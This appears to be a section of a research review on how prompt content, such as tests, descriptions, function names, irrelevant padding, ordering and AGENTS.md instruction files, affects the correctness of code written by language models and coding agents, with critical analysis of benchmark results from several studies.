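Interface information probably matters more on MBPP than on HumanEval. The first prompt must have given GPT-4 Turbo the function names in some form, because it could hardly have solved 70% of the tasks by guessing names like find_Volume. But a name doesn't specify the form of the arguments or output. Llama 3 gained 29.57 points on MBPP but only 13.41 on HumanEval, which fits the finding by Uniyal and colleagues that many apparent failures on MBPP are reasonable programs with a different interface. However, GPT-4-32k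 gained almost 14 points on MBPP even though its prompts already named the function and its parameters, so the tests could add only the form of the values and the expected behavior.

### How many tests to show

Mathews and Nagappan studied how the number of tests in the prompt affects correctness, using the 398 MBPP problems with at least three human-written tests and the 143 HumanEval problems with at least four. They added the tests one by one and left out the repair loop. GPT-4 Turbo generally solved more problems with more tests. The improvement faded by the third test on MBPP but showed no sign of leveling off on HumanEval.

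GPT-4-32k's results differ between the two benchmarks in the same way. The first test produced about 81% of the total gain on MBPP but only 47% on HumanEval. Mathews and Nagappan suggest that MBPP problems are more often vague than complex. One test can show what kind of value the function should return, but each edge case may need its own test.

With more tests, GPT-4 Turbo also failed some problems that it had solved with fewer. Mathews and Nagappan do not say how many problems this affected. They suspect the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model makes poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. That seems doubtful, since three or four short tests do not make a prompt very long. Some or all of these failures may be due to chance.

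The researchers also measured line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during a test. The first test alone ran every line of the reference solution in 92.4% of the MBPP problems and 75% of the HumanEval problems. They suggest this is another reason additional tests helped less on MBPP. But a test can run every line without showing exactly what the function should do. One MBPP task asks for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The description leaves unclear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. The reference solution rejects it because it has three sequences instead of two. That solution is a single pattern search, so any test runs all of it. MBPP provides three tests for this task, but none of their strings contains a second underscore, so even all three together don't show whether "aa_bb_cc" should count.

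### Choosing tests that separate the candidates

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) presents TiCoder, a system that would handle the underscore task by asking the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. TiCoder has Codex write 100 candidate programs and 50 candidate tests. It runs the programs on the tests, then picks one test and asks the user whether it is correct. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. If the user says no, it discards those that pass. Users don't have to think of the tests themselves, and even a wrong test can be useful.

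TiCoder prefers tests on which the programs disagree. It gives each test t the score

score(t) = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

where P is the number of remaining programs that pass the test and F the number that fail it. If 50 pass and 50 fail, the score is 1, and either answer removes half the programs. If 90 pass and 10 fail, the score is 0.11, and a yes removes only 10. A test that all the programs pass scores 0 because confirming it removes none of them.

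TiCoder counts programs that crash as neither passing nor failing, which can lead it to choose a useless test. In an example from Fakhoury and colleagues, the top-ranked test for a function called zero_count used an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, giving the test a score of 0.73. But the reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the correct answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not discard anything.

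Lahiri and colleagues used the reference solutions to simulate a user who always answers correctly. After one question, TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct for 70.73% of MBPP tasks and 55.28% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 48.24% and 30.49% for Codex alone. These comparisons overstate TiCoder's advantage because the Codex figures are averages over programs sampled at a temperature of 0.8. When Codex wrote a single program at temperature 0, it solved 61.59% of MBPP and 44.02% of HumanEval, which reduces the gains to about 9 and 11 percentage points. CodeT, which ranks programs using model-written tests and no user input, reached 63.70% on MBPP and 58.54% on HumanEval. Its HumanEval result was better than TiCoder's after one question.

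The choice of test made a large difference. When TiCoder's questions used random tests instead of the highest-scoring ones, its result after one question fell from 70.72% to 63.23% on MBPP and from 55.27% to 48.44% on HumanEval. After five questions, the gap was 14 points on MBPP and 27 on HumanEval. This experiment used the tests to filter finished programs and did not put them in the prompt. Still, a test that some of a model's candidate programs pass and others fail is probably a good one to include in the prompt, because it clarifies a requirement on which those programs differ.

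Fakhoury and colleagues compared using tests to filter generated programs with showing the tests in the prompt. With filtering based on one question to a simulated user, GPT-4-32k reached 81.56% on MBPP and 76.10% on HumanEval. With all the tests used to judge the code in the prompt and no filtering, it reached 80.88% and 70.39%. Filtering a pool of 100 programs with one well-chosen test was at least as useful as putting the full set of tests in the prompt, although generating and running 100 programs takes more compute.

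Real users sometimes answer questions about tests incorrectly. In a study with 15 programmers, Fakhoury and colleagues asked each participant to find the correct program for three MBPP tasks, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five programs without any tests. With the second, participants said whether two tests should pass, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. With the third, participants saw only the test inputs and had to supply the outputs. Participants got the task right 40% of the time without tests, 84% with the yes-or-no questions and 64% when they supplied the outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with both test-based assistants and took about as long as they did without tests. Some of the benefit may have come from having three or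 four programs to check instead of five.

Supplying an output was harder than checking one. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], half the participants who had to supply the output answered 3, although the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in accepted it. A wrong answer causes TiCoder to discard every correct program, so the simulated results are an upper limit on what real users would achieve.

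### Examples compared with other details

A programmer could also describe edge cases in words, summarize the method or state the limits on its inputs. In *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation*, Fagadau, Mariani and colleagues (2024) compared these additions by sending 124,800 prompts to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code in an editor. The prompts covered 200 Java methods, half from LeetCode and half from projects on GitHub. For each LeetCode problem, the researchers combined eight features of content and style into 1,152 versions of the prompt, half of them with examples. Copilot always had the method's signature, so the examples could add less information about the interface than they would in a prompt without a signature.

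On the LeetCode problems, examples significantly increased both the share of programs that compiled and the share that passed all the tests. A short summary of the method's purpose also increased the share that passed. Describing edge cases in words or stating limits on the inputs had no significant effect. Fagadau and colleagues note that examples and descriptions of edge cases partly overlap. But on the GitHub methods, whose prompts had no examples, describing edge cases did not significantly improve correctness either. When prompts described edge cases, Copilot often added checks, some of them unnecessary, which made the code longer and more complex.

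The evidence has several weaknesses. Only 12% of the programs for LeetCode problems passed all the tests and 75% did not compile, so the version of Copilot tested was much weaker than current tools. The significance test treated the 115,200 LeetCode prompts as independent, although they came from only 100 problems, so it probably overstated how certain the differences are. Some examples also included a sentence explaining the output, so they described the task as well as testing it. LeetCode publishes its examples with its problems, so including them may have helped Copilot recall a solution. However, Khojah and colleagues also found that examples helped two stronger models on functions from real projects.

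### Replacing the description with tests

If tests carry so much information, a programmer might leave out the description. Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023), in *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, tried this with five models. Their "104 coding problems" are 26 problems with four prompts each, all written by GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. One prompt contained only the description, one added tests to it, and one contained only tests. The fourth also contained only tests, but replaced the function's name with the word "function". The researchers checked the programs with tests that were not in the prompts.

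Each model could score up to 63 for each type of prompt. The table gives the totals for all five models and for the four newer than text-davinci-002.

| Prompt | All five models (out of 315) | Without text-davinci-002 (out of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 231 | 203 |
| Description and tests | 228 | 212 |
| Description only | 222 | 201 |
| Tests only, function name hidden | 200 | 179 |

Tests alone scored highest by a small margin, but only because text-davinci-002 did badly when given both a description and tests. Without that model, the combination scored highest. There were only 26 problems, so neither ranking is strong evidence. The results suggest that, for simple functions, these models could work about as well from named tests as from a description.

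Hiding the function's name lowered the total by 31, the largest difference in the experiment. A descriptive name is a very short description, so a prompt with named tests still describes the task partly in words. One of the problems was to sort the even numbers in a list and leave the odd ones in place. Its first test expects [5, 3, 2, 8, 1, 4] to become [5, 3, 2, 4, 1, 8]. The second expects [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] to stay the same, so a function that returns its input unchanged would also pass. Without a name or description, the model has to infer the rule almost entirely from the first test.

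Piya and Sullivan (2023), in *LLM4TDD*, found that a function name can also mislead the model. They gave ChatGPT tests for LeetCode problems one at a time, without the problem statements. In one trial they combined the name findMedianSortedArrays with tests for a different problem, and ChatGPT ignored the test and wrote code to find the median. They therefore recommend neutral function names. This is compatible with the findings of Murr and colleagues, because the names removed in that study suited the task.

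ChatGPT solved 62 of the 70 problems in this study, as judged by LeetCode's own tests, but it had a lot of help. When a program failed, Piya and Sullivan told ChatGPT which test had failed. If it kept repeating the same code, which happened on 27 problems, they gave hints, sometimes about which data structure to use. On 23 problems, a change made to pass a new test caused the program to fail an earlier one. On average, ChatGPT needed eight prompts for every five tests. It may also have recalled some problems from its training data. Given only the signature `code234(head: Optional[ListNode]) -> bool` and no tests, ChatGPT correctly guessed what LeetCode problem 234 was about and produced the site's first example. After trying eight problems, the researchers concluded that this was probably a lucky guess, though eight is too few to rule out recall.

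Some tests misled ChatGPT because they fit more than one task, a confusion that a description would have avoided. One problem asks for the largest number of pieces a list can be cut into so that sorting each piece separately leaves the whole list sorted. The first test paired [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] with the answer 1, and ChatGPT treated the task as finding the smallest number. The next test paired [2, 1, 3, 4, 4] with the answer 4, and ChatGPT switched to counting the distinct numbers, although the first list has five of them. It kept this interpretation even after a third test paired [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] with the answer 5.

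The quality and form of the tests affected how many prompts ChatGPT needed to reach a correct solution. Piya and Sullivan designed their own tests by dividing the possible inputs into groups, such as empty lists, lists with one element and longer lists, and covering each group. On a small set of problems, ChatGPT needed about twice as many prompts with automatically generated tests as with theirs. On ten problems, it also needed about twice as many when the tests were described in plain English instead of code. It often responded to the English versions with incomplete programs or with a separate rule for each example.

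Cui's benchmark WebApp1K is a much larger experiment with tests alone. It consists of 1,000 small web applications, each with two tests, one for an action that succeeds and one for an action that fails. In one example, a simulated user types "Great post!" into a field labeled "Add a comment", clicks "Submit" and should see "Comment added successfully". OpenAI's o1-preview passed both tests on 95.2% of its first attempts, DeepSeek-R1 on 92.7%, GPT-4o on 88.5% and the small Llama 3 8B on 6.8%. The strongest models of 2024 and early 2025 could therefore build simple applications from tests alone. But these tests are close to descriptions, because they contain readable labels and messages and give the user's actions in order. Cui also judged the code on the same tests that were in the prompt, and did not try a prompt with only a description.

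Performance fell sharply when Cui combined two tasks, so that a single page had to pass four tests. Some drop is expected, because the model has to get two features right. If success on the two features were independent, a model that succeeds on 90% of single tasks would succeed on 81% of pairs. The table compares this prediction with the actual results.

| Model | One feature | Predicted for two | Actual for two |
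|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 85.9% | 68.7% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 88.2% | 66.7% |
| o1-preview | 95.2% | 90.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 78.3% | 53.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well as predicted, but the other four models fell short by 17 to 25 points. In one combined task, o1-preview had to write a page that let users add a comment and listed all the blog posts. Its code passed three of the four tests but left out the message "Internal Server Error", which the last test required, even though the model had solved both tasks separately. Cui thinks the model missed an instruction because the prompt was longer. But the prompt was only about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and fitting two features into one page is also a harder programming task. Adding unrelated tests while still asking for a single feature would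 show whether a longer prompt alone is enough to cause the failures.

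## When does more context stop helping, or make the code worse?

A longer description mostly stops helping after about 100 words for short Python functions, but extra detail keeps helping well beyond that for parallel programs, which split their work among several processors. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, measured both effects by keeping the signature fixed and varying the description from nothing to a full account of the solution.

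### From a bare signature to a full account of the solution

The tasks came from HumanEval and ParEval, a set of scientific programming tasks in C++. The ParEval portion had 60 ordinary (serial) tasks and 60 that require OpenMP, a standard tool for parallel code. For each task, GPT-4.1 read the reference solution and described it step by step. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then condensed the description into summaries of 10 to 200 words. Every prompt also contained the signature and any imports or helper functions. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with one program per task.

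| Description | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None (signature only) | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full account | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's own description | 86.6% | 66.7% |

The signature alone was enough for about 46 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and almost half of the OpenMP tasks. Some ParEval signatures nearly describe the whole task. For example, one function is called prefixSum and takes a list of numbers and a second list for the output. On HumanEval, adding the first 50 words of the description raised the score from 28.0% to 79.9%, and 100 words raised it to 86.0%.

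The drop on HumanEval from 92.1% to 86.0% is ten tasks. Zi and colleagues suggest that redundant text in very long descriptions hinders the model, but they do not report how many tasks it newly solved and how many it newly failed. If it newly failed 20 and newly solved 10, a split that uneven would occur by chance in about one experiment in ten. The model also did about as well with the full account as with HumanEval's own short docstrings, so this is weak evidence that too much detail does harm.

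The 30-point rise on OpenMP tasks, from 66.7% to 96.7%, overstates what a programmer could gain by writing more. The detailed descriptions came from the reference solutions, so they explain how to solve the task as well as what the code should do. One ParEval task asks for an inverse Fourier transform and supplies a function for the forward transform. The detailed version gives the method, which is to flip the sign of each number's imaginary part, run the forward transform, flip the signs again and divide by the number of elements. Even the ten-word summary names this method.

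Zi and colleagues also screened the detailed prompts with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B itself. They edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP prompts until the model could solve the tasks. If the model would have failed all 19 without these changes, it would have solved at most 41 tasks (68%), compared with 40 using the original prompts. In that worst case, nearly all of the gain would come from the screening. The screening affects the serial results less, because only six prompts needed rework. The score on those tasks rose from 80.0% to 98.3%, and at least 54 of the 60 prompts (90%) met the researchers' standard without rework.

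The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gives a fairer check because it was not used in the screening. When it was given a random 80% of the paragraphs from the full account, its score rose from 30.0% to 42.9% on the OpenMP tasks and from 51.7% to 63.7% on the serial ones. The added detail therefore helped on these tasks, although this model also benefited from the reworked text.

On HumanEval, the same treatment lowered the small model's score from 65.9% to 58.7% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.6% to 74.7%. The larger model did better with a 100-word summary of the whole solution than with four-fifths of a much longer text. A missing paragraph can contain a step the model needs, and the new descriptions also replaced the examples in the original docstrings.

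### Which missing details matter

*Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) examines which missing prompt details make a model fail. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, tasks from BigCodeBench and the EvalPlus versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The prompts already contained the function signature. The researchers kept only the tasks that a model failed all ten times, then gave the model the test errors for up to five rounds of repair. When a model produced a correct program, it rewrote the original prompt to add the missing details. The new prompt counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts without feedback produced correct code.

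The four models had 2,369 such failures between them. Repair solved 986, and 690 of those led to a working prompt. So even with a correct program to work from, a better description fixed only 29% of the persistent failures. Midolo and colleagues classified the changes in 627 of the new prompts, each of which could contain several kinds.

| Added detail | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
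| Algorithm, definition or formula | 57% | The rule that generates the Jacobsthal numbers |
| Input and output format | 44% | The labels on the axes of a plot |
| More examples | 24% | Calls in which one or both lists are empty |
| Conditions on the result | 23% | A minus sign before the binary form of a negative number |
| Libraries and their purpose | 19% | A special dictionary type for counting letters |
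| Errors to raise | 12% | An error if the data cover more than one year |
| Firmer wording | 9% | "Must" in place of "should" |
| Conditions on the input | 7% | A backup folder with enough free space |

Fixing inconsistent names for the same variable (3%) and replacing a vague "otherwise" with an explicit condition (1%) were rare.

These percentages show how often a model added each kind of detail, not how often that detail mattered, because Midolo and colleagues did not test the additions by removing them one at a time. A model that has just seen a correct program is also likely to add details of its algorithm to the description, whether or not they are needed. For one task, GPT-4o mini added that the function should count divisors only up to the square root of the number, which affects speed but not the answer.

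The format details are more convincing, because even a highly skilled model couldn't guess them. One original prompt asked for a plot, but the model's code passed only after the prompt specified the labels "Frequency [Hz]" and "Frequency Spectrum Magnitude". The researchers meant to exclude details that a programmer could know only from the tests, and these labels are close to being such details. They resemble the names that some SWE-bench tests require but the task descriptions never mention.

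Similarly, Zi and colleagues found that longer summaries more often covered input and output formats, edge cases and the steps of the solution. This is at most weak evidence, since a longer text covers more of almost everything. What a good description contains may also depend on the programming language. *BioCoder* (2023), a bioinformatics benchmark, found that its longer descriptions helped more with Python than with Java.

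### Deleting a single requirement

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, damaged complete problem descriptions from HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Where possible, GPT-5-mini produced three altered versions of each prompt. One left out a single requirement, one used vaguer words and names, and one contained typing and formatting errors. Ten models then wrote one program for each version at temperature 0, and the tests stayed the same.

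Deleting one requirement lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Typing errors lowered it by about one point on HumanEval and less on LiveCodeBench. Stronger models also did worse when a requirement was missing. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval, and they lost 4.0 and 1.5 points, respectively, on LiveCodeBench.

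Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. Contest problems are much longer than HumanEval's docstrings, and their constraints, input and output rules, and worked examples often repeat the same information. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The damaged version omits "distinct positive", but a reader can infer both words from an example that gives the answer 3 for n = 2 and k = 6. If negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum, and if repeats were allowed, the answer would be 1 + 1 = 2.

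Part of the difference arises because the ten models had much less to lose on LiveCodeBench, where they solved an average of 24% of the problems, compared with 73% on HumanEval. Relative to these starting scores, deleting a requirement reduced the number of solved tasks by 16% on HumanEval and 4% on LiveCodeBench. That is a ratio of about 4, compared with 13 for the absolute drops of 11.8 and 0.9 percentage points. GPT-5-mini, which solved over half of the LiveCodeBench problems, had relative losses of 10% on HumanEval and 8% on LiveCodeBench. Redundancy therefore gave it little protection, though Claude Sonnet 4 lost only 3% on LiveCodeBench.

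Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) tested older models in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation* by removing parts of HumanEval prompts, separately and together. For a later version of Codex, replacing the function's name with "func" lowered pass@1 from 49.4% to 44.5%, and removing the examples lowered it to 41.4%. Doing both lowered it to 34.1%, a loss of 15.3 points, which is more than the separate losses combined (12.9 points). This suggests that the name and the examples partly substitute for each other, so each helps less when the other is present. The weaker models did not show this pattern.

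The researchers also deleted keywords from the descriptions, but only where a filter marked the same information as present in the rest of the prompt. Codex's score still fell to 37.1%. A model may fail to use information that appears only once in the prompt.

### When deleting a requirement fixes the code

The average changes on LiveCodeBench are small because many gains and losses on individual tasks offset each other. Across the ten models, vaguer wording produced 411 gains and 430 losses, and deleting a requirement produced 294 gains and 387 losses. On HumanEval, deleting a requirement produced 47 gains and 240 losses.

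Akli and colleagues divide each model's gains by its losses, then average the ratios. On LiveCodeBench, the average is 0.99 for vaguer wording and 0.89 for deleted requirements. The second figure understates the harm from deletions, because StarCoder2's 24 gains and 12 losses count as much as GPT-5-mini's 65 gains and 105 losses. (The paper lists GPT-5-mini's counts under GPT-4o-mini, but they fit GPT-5-mini's scores.) Dividing total gains by total losses gives 0.76 instead. Chance would produce a split as uneven as GPT-5-mini's in fewer than one experiment in 300.

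The gains are still surprising, since the damaged prompts contain less information. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program has to find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The figures in the paper fit a network of three roads, with lengths 2, 3 and 4, that meet at one city. Traveling every road out and back would take 2 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 18. The traveler does not have to return to the start, so the journey can skip one pass along the longest route between two cities, which is 3 + 4 = 7. The correct answer is 18 − 7 = 11.

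With the full prompt, the model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route, so it returned 18 − 4 = 14. After Akli and colleagues deleted the line stating that each road's length is between 1 and 10⁹, the model wrote a program that searched for the longest route and returned 11.

The deleted line was true but irrelevant to the choice of algorithm. Akli and colleagues think that the large bound, together with a warning in the examples about overflow (when a number is too large for the space reserved for it), prompted the model to use a memorized shortcut. This is possible, but deleting some other line might also have fixed the program. Deleting unrelated lines, or generating many programs from each version of the prompt, would show whether the bound was responsible. A prompt can also mislead by being wrong, as when a test contradicts the description.

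Akli and colleagues read all 54 cases in which deleting a requirement improved Claude Sonnet 4's code, and assigned a cause to 50 of them. In 19, they concluded that the deleted line had suggested the wrong algorithm. In 21, the original program used the right algorithm but read its input in the wrong format. They believe that constraints written in the style of LeetCode led the model to expect a different input format. If so, the largest group of gains came from removing misleading cues about the interface. In nine more cases, the deleted bound seemed to have encouraged a buggy optimization.

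However, it is easy to find a plausible cause after the fact, and the researchers did not analyze Claude's 69 losses in this way. Their main argument against chance is that some tasks improved for several models. With vaguer wording, 69 tasks improved for at least two models, but about 58 would have if each model's gains had fallen on random tasks. With requirements deleted, 27 tasks improved for at least two models, compared with about 31 expected by chance. The only clear excess is with vaguer wording, where 15 tasks improved for three or more models, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Even that excess could arise without misleading cues, because some tasks are borderline for many models, so their results change easily.

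Some cues probably do mislead models. For example, the function name findMedianSortedArrays led ChatGPT to ignore a test. But the LiveCodeBench results do not show that misleading cues are common, and on balance deleting requirements made the code worse. Akli and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say that controlled experiments would be needed to confirm the causes.

### Familiar names and wording

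On HumanEval, Akli and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of vaguer wording from that of new names. They first reworded the docstrings but kept the functions' names, then changed the names too. The table gives the change in pass@1, in percentage points, at each step. These changes are calculated from the underlying scores because the differences printed for DeepSeek-Coder-33B do not match those scores.

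| Model | Effect of new wording | Further effect of new names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −3.1 | −9.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | −2.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Codestral-22B | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| StarCoder2-15B | −11.0 | −0.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | −9.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −5.4 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.6 | −7.3 |
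| Average | −3.9 | −3.2 |

The second column may include the effect of removing type annotations as well as changing names. In the paper's example, the rewriting turned `intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int) -> List[int]` into `place_between(items, filler)`, which has no types. Testing new names with the old types would separate the two effects.

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost similar amounts overall, but most of GPT-5-mini's additional failures were programs that did not run, while nearly all of Claude's ran but gave wrong results. GPT-5-mini's losses may therefore be due more to the interface than to misunderstanding the task.

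Rewording a prompt can lower scores even when the meaning stays the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, tested five small models on 12,834 altered HumanEval prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the descriptions, DeepSeek's pass@1 fell from 68.0% to 60.1% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 57.6% to 54.1%. Some paraphrases may have lost a detail. The original wording may also have helped the models recall solutions, in which case the drop would be smaller on new tasks.

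Wang and colleagues also report that typos in variable names sometimes improved the code, but only by about one point for DeepSeek and Llama 3.1. The other three models did slightly worse.

In their experiments, every model's average score fell when the prompt included between one and ten extra examples from HumanEval's own tests, from 68.0% to 62.5% for DeepSeek and from 57.6% to 50.4% for Llama 3.1. But the two averages weight tasks differently. A task with ten spare tests yielded ten new prompts and a task with two yielded only two, so tasks with more spare tests count for more in the new average than in the original one. The drop therefore may not contradict the experiments in which GPT-4 solved more problems with more tests. Removing all the examples from the docstrings, a comparison without this problem, lowered DeepSeek's score by almost 12 points, so those examples clearly helped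 that model. Whether additional ones hurt it remains uncertain.

### Irrelevant text and long prompts

Longer prompts can make code worse even when the added text has no content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took HumanEval problems, each a function header and docstring, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding before the instruction to complete the function. In one version, the padding was blank space. GPT-4o solved 68.3% of the problems without padding and 3.1 percentage points fewer with 30,000 blank tokens. Gemini 2.0 lost 11.0 points with 7,500 tokens but 1.8 with 30,000, so its score did not fall steadily with length. The result for Claude is unclear because the paper prints identical figures for it on two different tasks.

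Small open models lost much more accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 57.3% of the tasks without padding, lost about 19 points with 30,000 blank tokens. When the researchers masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, the score fell 50 points below the unpadded result, to 12 of the 164 tasks. Masking removes the distraction but keeps the distance between the docstring and the instruction, and Du and colleagues think training accustoms models to shorter distances. Oddly, masked padding lowered the score more than visible blanks did, so the masking itself may have disrupted the model.

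A model's code can get worse as the prompt grows even when the model can still find the task. Du and colleagues separately asked the open models to repeat the task word for word. When the prompt was padded with essays, Mistral 7B got better at repeating HumanEval tasks as the prompt grew, but its code got worse. On mathematics problems, Mistral recovered much of the lost accuracy when it first copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem from that copy alone. Du and colleagues did not report results for this method on code.

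Newer reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, seem to lose little accuracy on code when irrelevant text is added to the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before each problem. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 87% to 85% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 89% to 88%, although both wrote clearly shorter reasoning. The losses were larger on olympiad mathematics, where gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0% and used less than half as many reasoning tokens.

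The models wrote briefly that the plays were irrelevant and moved on, but they checked their answers less. To test this, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's finished reasoning and let the model continue. Without padding, it ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of padding, it did so 46% of the time and used words like "wait" and "alternatively" less often. Among the mathematics problems that the researchers examined by difficulty, the padding did most of its harm on the medium and hard ones. A coding benchmark on which a model already scores almost 90% may contain too few hard problems to show the same effect.

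Rodionov and colleagues also put two unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt, which barely lengthened it. The share of problems solved fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for all five models. Cui similarly found that models did much worse when one web page had to pass the tests for two features. Having two tasks may be enough to cause a drop, even if the prompt is short and the code is easy to combine.

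In real projects, a longer prompt usually adds both useful and irrelevant code, so it can help or hurt. *RepoReasoner* (2026) compared 10,000 with 30,000 tokens of project code on a related task, predicting a program's output. The longer context raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 36.0% to 40.3% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the version specialized for code, from 40.4% to 37.8%. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), models that answered questions about code often failed when the prompt contained irrelevant code alongside the evidence they needed.

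### The order of the parts

Programmers also have to decide how to order the context. Fagadau and colleagues recommend a short summary, then a fuller description, then examples, but they call this a conjecture and did not compare different orders. The available experiments on order mostly rearrange code or padding, rather than the signature, description and tests of a single function.

Placing the relevant text next to the final question does not fully prevent the harm from long prompts. When Du and colleagues moved the task from the beginning of the prompt to just before the question, with the blank space ahead of it, Llama's scores still fell by up to 20 points and Mistral's by up to 17, depending on the type of task.

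Zi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the order of steps matters little. When they selected paragraphs at random, the selection could also change their order. In the printed example, the third step of the Fourier transform comes before the first. They also tried deleting a continuous block of sentences, which left the rest in order, and the scores followed a similar pattern. If the scrambled order had confused the models badly, the two methods should have given clearly different results.

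Order can matter more when a prompt contains several pieces of code. *Order Matters!* (2024) tested models on finding the faulty method in a program. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.4%, when the faulty methods came last, and the models tended to favor methods near the beginning. But a bias towards the first items when picking from a list may not affect how a model writes a function.

*Beyond More Context* (2025) tested code completion, which is closer to code generation, with the most relevant other files from the project added to the prompt. Putting the most relevant file last instead of first improved the results by 3% for Python and made no measurable difference for Kotlin. But when the prompt was too long, the software cut text from the beginning, so putting the most relevant file first may sometimes have removed it altogether. With five short chunks of code instead of whole files, the same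 change in order lowered all four reported scores, in one case from 0.68 to 0.52. Putting the most relevant code last therefore doesn't reliably help.

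## Does added context still help agents that work in whole repositories?

Added context still helps a coding agent, but mainly when it contains something the agent can't find in the project or check for itself. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, good tests raised success rates considerably. Files that introduce a project to the agent made no measurable difference to success rates but raised costs by about a fifth.

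A coding agent is a language model with tools for actions such as opening files, searching for names, editing code and running commands. The model requests an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and this repeats until the model submits its work. The agent usually works in a repository, which holds all of a project's files.

An agent that has to change an existing function can open the file and read the signature, so a signature in the prompt only saves it a step or two. The agent can't look up the name of a function that doesn't exist yet, such as get_annotation, which pylint's hidden tests import. An agent can run tests as well as read them, and use the results to repair its code. Most experiments with agents both show the tests and let the agent run them, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helps.

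### Instruction files

Many repositories now contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load into their prompts. It typically gives an overview of the project, the commands for building and testing it, and the developers' coding conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these files on four agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. The study used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such a file.

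Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's own set-up command. Each agent also attempted the new tasks once with the developers' file. The table shows average changes across the four agents. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect.

| Tasks | Author of the file | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
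|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Model | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| New tasks | Model | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| New tasks | Developers | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but neither kind clearly beat having no file. On the new tasks, the developers' file raised the average cost per task from $1.15 to $1.30 for Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2.

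The instruction files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But they did not reach the files that needed changing any sooner, even though most of the instruction files contained an overview of the project. An agent can get the same overview by listing the folders and searching. GPT-5.1 mini also spent steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it when its text was already in the prompt.

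The experiment may understate how useful the files are. Developers often use them to state conventions, and tests of a program's behavior do not check most of these. For the new tasks, a model also turned each issue into a detailed specification, which left less for the file to add. The 138 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points from the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documentation does not cover.

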